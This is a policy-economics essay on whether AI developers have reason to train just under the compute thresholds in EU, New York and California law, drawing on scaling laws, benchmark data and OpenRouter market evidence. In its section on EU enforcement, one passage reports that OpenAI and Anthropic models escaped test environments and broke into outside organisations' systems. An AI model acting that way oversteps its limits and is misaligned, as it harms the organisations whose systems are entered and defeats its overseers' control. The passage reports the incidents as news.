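Rivals and lawyers can read a published safety framework. The New York and California laws require it to cover the company's risk thresholds, mitigations, outside evaluations, cybersecurity practices and internal governance. If a developer skipped a step in its framework and the model later caused serious harm, a plaintiff could cite the company's own written standard. A plaintiff could also sue a developer below the threshold, but would have less of the company's own writing to cite.

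I think disclosure rules add only a modest burden for companies that already publish system cards and safety policies, since most of the information is public before the law applies. These companies do lose some freedom to drop a commitment quietly. Incident reports are more sensitive, but they go to officials. Cooley notes that New York's new office can share them with other government bodies, including the state attorney general. California also protects employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks, so some disclosures are outside the company's control.

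In Europe, the summary of training content may be the document that rivals and litigants most want to see. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission wants copyright holders to be able to find out whether a developer may have used their work, and to exercise their rights. Developers who train just under the compute threshold must still provide this summary.

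Security could be the most expensive of these duties. At the salary The Future Society uses for a red teamer, 25 security engineers would cost about as much in a year as renting the compute for a 10^25 run. A company would hire some of them anyway for fear of theft, but the Commission's first questions to developers also covered what Mondaq calls human and AI-related risks, which go beyond theft by outsiders. Competition gives a company less reason to pay for protection against its own model, at least until something goes wrong.

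Giving European regulators access to models likewise adds less of a burden for a developer that has already promised a government access than for one that has never let a government in. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said before its enforcement powers took effect that access would become mandatory where necessary, according to Agence Europe. If a provider's written answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself, which takes staff time and exposes trade secrets to more people. Anthropic has already promised the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

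### How much the fines matter

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company earning $1 billion a week, the maximum is $1.56 billion, nearly eight times the cost of the four-week delay. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a company with €50 million in turnover could face a fine of 30% of it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about ten minutes of sales for the larger company.

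These fines are maximums, and a developer under 10^25 FLOP can be fined too, because the Commission can also enforce the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The cost of crossing the threshold is therefore the increase in the expected fine. If crossing raised the yearly chance of a maximum fine by one percentage point, it would cost the larger company $15.6 million a year on average. That percentage is only an illustration, because the Commission has no record of fining model providers from which to estimate it.

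A developer also shouldn't add the fine for not complying to the full cost of complying, though some risk remains even for a careful company. Slaughter and May points out that following the Code of Practice is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and that nobody knows yet whether the Commission would refrain from acting against a provider that had followed the Code if something went badly wrong.

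### What the EU has done since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers on 2 August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

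The second set concerned duties that apply both below and above 10^25 FLOP, so staying under the threshold would not have kept a company off that list. Crossing it added questions about Article 55 duties for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers.

Pressure then grew on OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke out of test environments during the summer. OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models got into those of three organisations. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission questioned both companies about the incidents in October and sent more questions on 6 November. ECO's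 *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) says that, according to Virkkunen, the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press.

It isn't clear that the Act covers what happened. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so experts doubt it applies, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. But a Commission official said it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If the official is right, developers who cross the threshold face some risk of penalties during development, before the model has earned anything.

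In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. For developers whose models haven't broken into anyone's systems, European enforcement has only meant answering a longer questionnaire.

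An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urges EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. It also asks for the capacity to check what providers declare about themselves, including their compute use. The AI Office has few enforcers for now. According to Agence Europe, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began. The compute threshold may also change, since the European Commission describes it as under review.

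### Why heavier duties give more reason to stop short

A law that mainly requires documents gives a developer little reason to shrink a model. California and New York both considered much stricter laws. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also included audit and shutdown requirements.

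The first RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, contained a similar ban. A large developer could not release a frontier model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley says critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model behaviour. The Act also required a yearly independent audit and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before any of it took effect, the March 2026 amendments removed the ban and the audit and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million.

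The ban would have mattered more than the fines. A developer can predict the cost of writing a report, but it can't easily predict whether a state will call a risk unreasonable. Suppose the company earning $1 billion a week saw a 5% chance that the ban would keep its new model off the market for a year. A year's lost sales would be $2.6 billion, so the expected loss is $130 million. A company would accept a considerably weaker model to avoid a cost that large, but it would hardly change its plans to avoid a transparency report, even though the threshold is 10^26 in both cases.

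Each duty that a legislature attaches to the same compute threshold adds to the cost of crossing it, and so raises how much value a developer would give up to stay below. This is the main reason to separate the threshold from the duties it triggers. Legislators also then have to guard more carefully against developers avoiding the threshold. The first version of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended version does not.

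A developer confident that its model was safe would expect little trouble from a ban on unreasonable risk, so developers with doubts about safety would have the most to gain from staying under the threshold. If such a developer trained a less capable model as a result, the law would have achieved part of its purpose. But a developer with efficient enough methods could produce a dangerous model just under 10^26 FLOP, and the law would not cover it even though it was written for such models.

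Stricter rules may come back. Slaughter and May quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". Whether such a rule would push developers to train below a compute threshold depends on how a legislature wrote it. If the threshold served only as the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, a developer that crossed it with a safe model would risk a delay for testing, but not the right to sell the model.

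## Estimating the capability lost by stopping short

A developer has to weigh the burden of crossing the threshold against the capability it loses by stopping short. Cutting a training run's compute by a tenth barely affects the results, but cutting it to a fiftieth may leave the developer with a model years behind its rivals.

### How capability grows with compute

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and their "loss" measures how wrong those predictions are. Scaling laws describe the regular curve that loss follows as training compute grows. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that loss falls so reliably as compute and data grow that a developer can roughly forecast a model's performance before training it. Compute and data have to grow together, because increasing only one soon stops helping much.

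The curves usually have this form, where C is training compute:

loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

The floor is the loss that no amount of training removes, a is a constant, and α is a small positive number that sets how fast the remaining, avoidable loss shrinks as compute grows. If α is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss. A developer that uses 10% less compute has about 1% more avoidable loss, and one that uses a fiftieth as much has 48% more. Because α is small, each doubling of compute brings a roughly similar improvement, which is why people call the returns logarithmic. Going from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, helps about as much as going from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26.

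Customers care about how many problems a model solves rather than its loss, but both follow similar curves as compute grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits the same kind of formula to the chance that a model solves a competition mathematics problem at least once in a given number of attempts. The fit covers about five orders of magnitude of compute, but it uses Pythia, a family of small research models, and the largest run took only 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/460 of the EU threshold.

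Individual abilities improve less predictably with scale than average performance does. Heim and Koessler note that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although on some of those, performance improved again with further scaling. On other tasks ability seems to jump, partly because answers are scored as all or nothing. A developer that stops just short of a threshold therefore can't rule out that a skill its customers want would appear just above it.

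The capability lost also depends on how a developer spends its compute. In *EvoLM* (2025), researchers trained models of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters on between 10 and 320 billion tokens of general text (pre-training), then trained them further on narrower tasks (post-training). Beyond a certain point, more pre-training gave the 1-billion-parameter model little or no extra ability after post-training. On small budgets, smaller models could even beat larger ones. All of these runs used less than a thousandth of the EU's 10^25 threshold, so they give little indication of where a commercial model would stop benefiting from more pre-training, but a developer working under a cap faces the same choice between a bigger model and a longer run.

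*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) comes closer to the developer's question because it estimates the best scores that models reach after post-training. Among models that had only been pre-trained, larger runs quite often gave lower scores than smaller ones. After post-training, the best attainable score rose much more steadily with pre-training compute. A company planning a product cares about the best attainable score, so the erratic results before post-training are no reason to think that it can shorten a run without losing capability.

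### How many points a tenfold increase buys

Epoch AI has compared models' test scores with estimates of their training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP do little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the rise is about 17 points, although Epoch AI warns in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that this trend is much noisier.

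If returns are logarithmic, the loss from stopping short is

points lost = points per tenfold × log10(preferred run ÷ threshold)

| Preferred run ÷ threshold | Compute given up | Points lost on GPQA Diamond | Points lost on MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 80% | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 90% | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| 50 | 98% | 20.4 | 28.9 |

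These numbers are rougher than they look. Epoch AI compared models that different companies built at different times, so compute wasn't the only difference between them. Larger models tended to come later and benefit from better methods, which makes the effect of compute look larger than it is. Errors in the compute estimates make the effect look smaller. Epoch AI also left out many of the strongest models, such as OpenAI's o1, because it had no compute estimates for them. Most of the models it included are from 2023 and 2024.

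A fairer comparison would use models that one developer released at the same time. Meta released Llama 3.1 in several sizes in July 2024, and two of them fall on either side of the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the 70-billion-parameter model took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the 405-billion-parameter model took 3.8 × 10^25. The smaller model scored 45% on GPQA Diamond and the larger one 51%. This 6-point gap is close to the roughly 8 points that the general trend predicts for 4.8 times the compute. But the test has few questions, and the standard error of the difference is almost 4 points, so the result is compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of about 13 points.

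The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used the whole Llama 3 family in the same way. Meta released eight text-only models in about eight months, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and tmychow assumed that its methods changed little in that time. By this estimate, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, improved on GPT-4 by as much as the trend predicts or slightly more.

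More recent figures exist only for the frontier as a whole. Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, from its own tests and other published results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cautions that the outside results generally don't come from one standard test set-up. According to Epoch AI's figures of November 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, while training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold increase is about 0.7 of a tenfold one, so dividing 14 by 0.7 gives 20 index points per tenfold increase in training compute.

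That calculation attributes all gains to compute, including those from better methods, so 20 points is probably too high. It is also crude because the models with the best scores have not always used the most compute. Still, it gives a rough sense of the effect of a small cut in compute. A developer whose preferred run is 1.1 times the threshold would lose at most about 0.8 index points, or three weeks of progress at the frontier. If its preferred run were twice the threshold, it would lose up to five months.

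### When compute is hard to game

Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds are hard to get around because training with less compute makes a model less capable. By contrast, they say, a developer might adjust a benchmark score to avoid regulation while keeping almost all of the model's ability. They think better algorithms don't weaken this argument, because algorithms improve with or without a threshold.

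I think the capability lost by stopping short would deter developers who want to train far above the threshold, but not those who want to train just above it. A company that wants to use ten times the threshold would lose 12 points on GPQA Diamond, about the gap between a strong product and a mediocre one. At 1.1 times the threshold, the loss would be half a point. The standard error of a single GPQA score is often about 3 points, so neither the company's customers nor its own engineers could be sure they had noticed the difference. Such a small cut would also do almost nothing for public safety, since the smaller model is about as risky as the one the developer wanted to build.

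The half-point estimate assumes that the developer can stop exactly at the threshold. If it leaves room for the 30% error that the Commission allows in compute estimates, it would aim for 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that wanted to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would then lose about 1.9 points, which is still small.

### What can replace training compute

Sara Hooker, who led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, is probably the best-known critic of the link between compute and capability. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer based on one of her essays, points to better data, better post-training and new architectures as ways to improve a model without a matching increase in compute. For example, Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Cohere, which has an interest in the rules as a developer itself,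 also worries that thresholds give developers an incentive to game the compute count rather than reduce risk.

Those examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the number of parameters isn't the same as compute. Llama 3 8B is about a ninth the size of the older Llama 2 70B but used nearly as much compute (7.2 × 10^23 FLOP against 8.1 × 10^23, in Epoch AI's data), because Meta trained it on far more text. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, released in June 2024, is a better example. It took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of the 2.1 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. It scored 43% on GPQA Diamond, ten points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-4, though it came out a year later and used different methods.

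Compute is a poor guide to capability when comparing one company's model with another's, or this year's with last year's. But a developer deciding how long to train its next model would use the same data and methods either way. Cleaner data would improve both the shorter and the longer run, so it wouldn't much reduce the capability lost by stopping short. The EU count ignores data quality. It also leaves out failed experiments, so a developer that stops short could use some of the saved compute to research better methods without coming any closer to the threshold.

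If returns to compute are logarithmic, an algorithmic improvement that helps equally at every scale doesn't change how much capability a developer loses by stopping short. Researchers measure such improvements by "compute-equivalent gain", which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines with a function f. If an old method reaches some level of performance with C operations, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). When f is 3 at every scale, a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method matches a run of 3 × 10^25 with the old one, and a run of 5 × 10^25 matches one of 1.5 × 10^26. Both models improve, but the larger run is still worth five times the smaller, so the gap in capability stays the same.

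But according to the paper, f can depend on scale. Some improvements help large runs more than small ones, which increases the capability lost by stopping short. An improvement that mainly helps small runs would reduce that loss. Algorithmic gains don't count toward the law's threshold, but the Commission can lower the threshold in response to them.

Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded, has changed the calculation more than anything else since the EU chose its threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to get about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. In late 2024, researchers found ways to make extra post-training worthwhile, and Epoch AI estimates that these cut the pre-training needed for a given performance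 by roughly a factor of ten. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI stresses that the factor is rough, rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

A developer could stay under the EU threshold by using 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 9 × 10^23 for post-training, a total of 9.9 × 10^24. If Epoch AI's factor holds, the result would match an older-style model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a large gain, but a rival above the threshold can use the same techniques. The gain therefore reduces the capability lost by stopping short only while the techniques work better on small models than on large ones.

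For a time, frontier AI developers did have real incentives to train just under compute thresholds. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI couldn't yet apply the new methods behind GPT-5 at GPT-4.5's scale, because larger models need longer and more expensive experiments and competition left no time to run them. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

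GPT-5 is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a frontier developer always wants the largest training run it can manage. But OpenAI chose that amount of compute because it was the best use of its time and machines, so GPT-5 is evidence about how large a run developers prefer, not about how much capability they lose by training below that size. If new methods shrink the preferred run from 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, it falls from 20 times the EU threshold to 5 times, and stopping just under the threshold loses about 8 points on GPQA Diamond instead of 16.

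Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, and at that rate a stage that starts at 1% of total compute soon makes up most of it. In the experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of a fixed compute total to give reinforcement learning rather than pretraining rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny, and the best share may be quite different at 10^25 FLOP, but both figures are well above the 1% starting share.

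The EU counts this compute along with other fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning used too little compute to make much difference. If post-training now takes 28% of the total, their rule would let a developer use almost 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in all and stay under the 10^25 threshold. Under the EU's rule, a developer staying below the threshold has less compute left for pre-training the more it uses for reinforcement learning.

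**Reasoning at the time of use.** A model can also use more compute when it answers, by thinking for longer or trying a problem several times. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that using more compute this way helped frontier models on all seven benchmarks tested. The gains beyond the budgets that developers usually publish were large on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam and cybersecurity tasks, but much smaller on HealthBench (medical advice) and two software engineering benchmarks.

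A developer that stops short could recover some of the lost capability in mathematics or security, and less in medicine or programming, by letting its model think for longer. But it would pay for the extra thinking on every answer, whereas it pays for training only once. In the earlier example, where running the model takes half of each extra dollar of sales, doubling the compute behind every answer would wipe out the profit. The larger model can also think for longer. The same tests suggest that newer models do better at large token budgets mainly because they can solve more problems and solve them more reliably, not because they use fewer tokens. If a larger training run has a similar effect, extra thinking helps the stronger model more, and the gap may not close.

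Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that extra compute at the time of use can replace some training compute, as can reusing an earlier model, and that the EU AI Act doesn't count compute at the time of use toward its threshold. Caputo also doubts that the Act's phrase about the cumulative compute used for training could cover the real source of reasoning models' ability unless a regulator stretched it quite far. Compute at the time of use therefore does more than any other substitute to reduce the capability lost by stopping short, but mainly for products that people use sparingly and for problems that justify a lot of reasoning.

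### A threshold that falls behind the frontier

The table shows the points lost at a single moment. The EU threshold has stayed at 10^25 while the largest runs have grown. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is a little faster than the fourfold annual growth since 2010 that Heim and Koessler reported.

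The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 50 times the EU threshold and five times the threshold in California and New York. A developer planning a run of that size would have to cut its compute by 98% to stay under the EU threshold, and would lose about 20 points on the GPQA Diamond benchmark. To stay under the state threshold, it would have to cut its compute by 80% and would lose about 8 points.

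Not every leading model is that large. Epoch AI found in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. It estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25, so most of these models used less than about 6 × 10^25. A developer at the top of that range would lose about 9 points by staying under the European threshold of 10^25 and nothing by staying under the American threshold of 10^26.

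There is little public information about newer models. Grok 4 was already out in September 2025, and a year later Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have trained larger models without giving outsiders enough information to estimate their compute. Nvidia's chief executive said 100,000 of its chips were used to train OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If those were H100s running at half their rated speed for 90 days, they would have performed about 4 × 10^26 operations. Newer chips would have done more, and a shorter run less, so this gives only the rough scale.

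Nearly all compute figures for closed models are outsiders' estimates, because the companies don't publish their own. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so the model may have been under the EU threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o's compute as "not known". Compute is easier to estimate for open models, but two methods still give 6.3 × 10^24 and 9.8 × 10^24 for Llama 3 70B. To find models that might be over 10^25, Epoch AI searched for those that score at least as well as models known to be over it. This search can miss a large run that produced a weak model, which would make compute look like a more reliable guide to capability than it is. Epoch AI writes in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones.

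The number of models over each threshold should still rise quickly. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP is xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The median projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The conservative and aggressive scenarios gave about 10 and 80 for 2027, so the forecast was very uncertain even two years ahead.

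The hardware to go far beyond the thresholds already exists. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs in a month. A run at the EU threshold is about half that size, so it would take the whole site less than a day. Compute could still grow more slowly after 2027. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, although developers could compensate by using more chips.

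A developer whose training compute grows with the frontier therefore loses more capability by stopping short each year that the threshold stays the same. Suppose its preferred run is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP this year and grows fivefold annually. Staying under the EU threshold would lower its GPQA Diamond score by half a point this year, about 9 points next year and about 17 the year after, when it would be training with less than 4% of the compute it wanted. If its preferred run grew by only 50% a year, it would reach the same position after about eight years, and the loss would grow by about 2 points a year.

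## Estimating what it is worth to have a frontier model

Giving up capability costs a developer money only if customers leave or pay less. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of competing models through one account. This evidence suggests that customers pay a lot more for a much better model, but that a small gap in test scores often matters less than how well a model fits the software they have already built.

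### What customers pay for a better model

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the prices of models on OpenRouter with their scores on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from eight benchmarks. Each extra point on the index was associated with a price about 3.9% higher. The estimate ranged from 2.9% to 5.2% depending on the controls used, such as a model's age and its maker.

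One of the eight benchmarks is GPQA Diamond, so these figures allow a rough conversion from lost capability to lost price. The table relies on the strong assumption that a developer's index score falls by as many points as its GPQA score. The other seven benchmarks may respond differently to training compute.

| Preferred run ÷ threshold | Points lost | Lower price at 3.9% a point | Lower price at 2.9% to 5.2% a point |
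|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 2% | 1–3% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 13% | 10–17% |
| 5 | 8.4 | 28% | 22–35% |
| 10 | 12.0 | 37% | 29–46% |
| 50 | 20.4 | 55% | 45–65% |

A lower price doesn't mean an equal loss of profit, because larger models usually cost more to run and part of their higher price pays for chips. The comparison is also between different companies' models, and a company that improves its own model often keeps the price the same. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly identical prices.

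The improvement lets a developer hold that price while other models get cheaper. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), prices halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but show no clear trend for flagships. A developer whose product slipped from the top class to the middle would therefore sell in a market where prices fall by more than a third each year. The flagship result is hard to interpret, though, because that class now includes reasoning models priced at 31.5 times the others on average.

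Many customers don't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues weighted the Intelligence Index by usage and found that half of all tokens in late 2025 came from models scoring below about 44, and nine tenths from models scoring below about 60. The best model scored over 70. The average score was highest for programming, at 51, and was 32 for translation. A developer that sells translation could probably train well below a compute threshold without losing much business, but one that sells coding tools could not.

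A developer that falls far behind also has to compete with models that anyone can download and host. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average gap since January at 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A frontier developer that halved its preferred training run could lose up to five months of progress, enough to put it behind the best open models. Because many hosts compete to offer the same open model, these models sell for about 87% less than closed models of equal capability, by Demirer and colleagues' estimate.

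Even so, the developer wouldn't have to cut its price by 87%. Open models' share of OpenRouter tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell to 25% by December. If customers cared only about price and benchmark scores, that share should have been much higher. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index doesn't capture some differences in quality, or that customers distrust open models because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer support.

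### How customers respond to a new release

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, followed usage on OpenRouter around three releases in early 2025. Usage of each new model jumped immediately and settled within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its users mainly from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and usage of rival models such as GPT-4o didn't visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook the models he compared it with, but none of those models lost users at the time. The method can't rule out other causes, since OpenRouter was growing quickly.

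If a new model takes most of its users from the company's previous one, its sales greatly overstate what the company gained by releasing it. The gain is mostly in keeping customers who might otherwise have left. Customers do leave. In December 2025, the ten most popular models handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens. The same ten handled about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic's share of all tokens peaked at 50% early in the year, before Google's rose above 40%.

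Benchmark scores explain only part of this movement. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60% on a coding benchmark without extended reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73%. Yet Claude was the most popular model in both coding apps that Fradkin studied. Programmers may have valued something the benchmark didn't measure, or their tools may have worked better with Claude.

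*State of AI* (2026), an industry study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, suggests that customers stay loyal because the first model able to do a particular job gets built into their software, and replacing it then takes work. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, while later groups left much faster. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never attracted a similarly loyal group.

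There is similar evidence for open models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that customers kept using the Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen models came out, probably because they had already tested it and tuned their prompts to it. The data are a snapshot of usage, so they can't show how quickly customers eventually moved to the newer models.

Customers also seem to choose a model first and then look for a good price on it. *State of AI* found that a model 10% cheaper than another had only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. Demirer and colleagues found that among hosts offering the same open model, a 10% lower price went with about 11% more usage. The *State of AI* figure probably understates how much price matters, because good models tend to be both popular and expensive.

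Economists often describe such markets with a logit model, in which better products win larger shares but some customers always prefer another one. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies it to AI developers. With only two companies charging the same price, a simplified version is

share of the better model = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ × capability gap))

where θ measures how much customers care about capability. If θ is 0.1 per point, a value chosen only for illustration, a half-point gap splits the market about 51 to 49 and a 12-point gap splits it 77 to 23. The value of a small gap therefore depends heavily on θ, which is likely to be higher for programming than for translation.

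Azeem Azhar, an analyst interviewed in excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*, estimated that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. One percentage point of that market is worth $1.1 billion a year, or about $21 million a week. Spending is also growing. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025, though that covers much more than access to models.

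OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the industry, so these sums may not apply to the rest of it. In April 2025 its users spent a little over $200,000 a day, or about $75 million a year. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by Demirer and colleagues, estimated that businesses were spending $8.4 billion on direct access to models by the middle of that year. OpenRouter's users are mostly young companies and app developers who can change models easily, and its data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. Larger companies appear to switch less. In Microsoft's data, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their usage to one model.

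### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 models that have taken first place since then, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to the latest leader in June 2026. Their median time in first place was about seven weeks, and none has stayed there for 100 days.

A company's lead can last much longer than a model's, because companies often overtake their own models. OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini in December 2024, and the two led for a combined 194 days. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led one after another for 161 days, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. To a developer deciding how large a model to train, these runs matter more than the seven weeks.

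Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point, although the uncertainty range for each score was nine or ten points wide. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch AI's analysis of how long leads last puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive, so a gap this small can reverse.

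Each week of a lead is worth more when the lead is short. A four-week delay uses up more than half of a seven-week lead. If a new model brings in an extra $50 million a week, as in the earlier delay example, the full lead is worth $350 million and the delay costs $200 million. The delay may cost more if a rival uses those weeks to release a better model. According to *State of AI*, the only users who stayed with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in large numbers were those who started in its launch month, July 2024. A developer that releases second may miss the customers who would have stayed longest.

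However, a lead that rivals can erase in seven weeks is worth much less than a lasting one. Extra sales of $50 million a week would total $2.6 billion over a year, compared with $350 million over seven weeks. Customers who expect a better model next month also have less reason to rebuild their software around this month's best. How long they stay after the lead ends matters about as much as the lead itself. If 40% of the extra sales continued for another 15 weeks, they would add $300 million to the $350 million.

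A company that stops just under a threshold can also lose first place. If its preferred run is 1.1 times the threshold, it gives up at most about 0.8 points on Epoch AI's index, but some new leaders have beaten the previous one by less than that. Losing first place is a much bigger concern at the American threshold than at the European one, which is 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company whose preferred run is just above the European threshold is unlikely to be competing for first place. It is more concerned with matching similarly priced models, and losing less than a point rarely changes how it compares with them.

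### What the frontier label brings

Having a frontier model can help a company in ways that don't immediately show up in sales. Researchers want to work on the most advanced systems, investors pay for the prospect of future profits, and governments consult the companies whose models they worry about. These benefits are plausible but hard to quantify. They also come from what the model can do rather than from its training compute, which most developers keep secret. A company that got close to the frontier with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have most of the prestige without the legal duties.

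Visible compliance may reassure cautious buyers. CSET expects companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice to gain trust as well as legal certainty. But the Code requires them to publish summaries of their safety documents only in limited circumstances, so most buyers would see little beyond the signature. A smaller developer can also adopt the same safety practices voluntarily and advertise them. The reputational benefit of crossing a threshold is therefore only the extra trust that comes from a legal duty and a regulator to enforce it.

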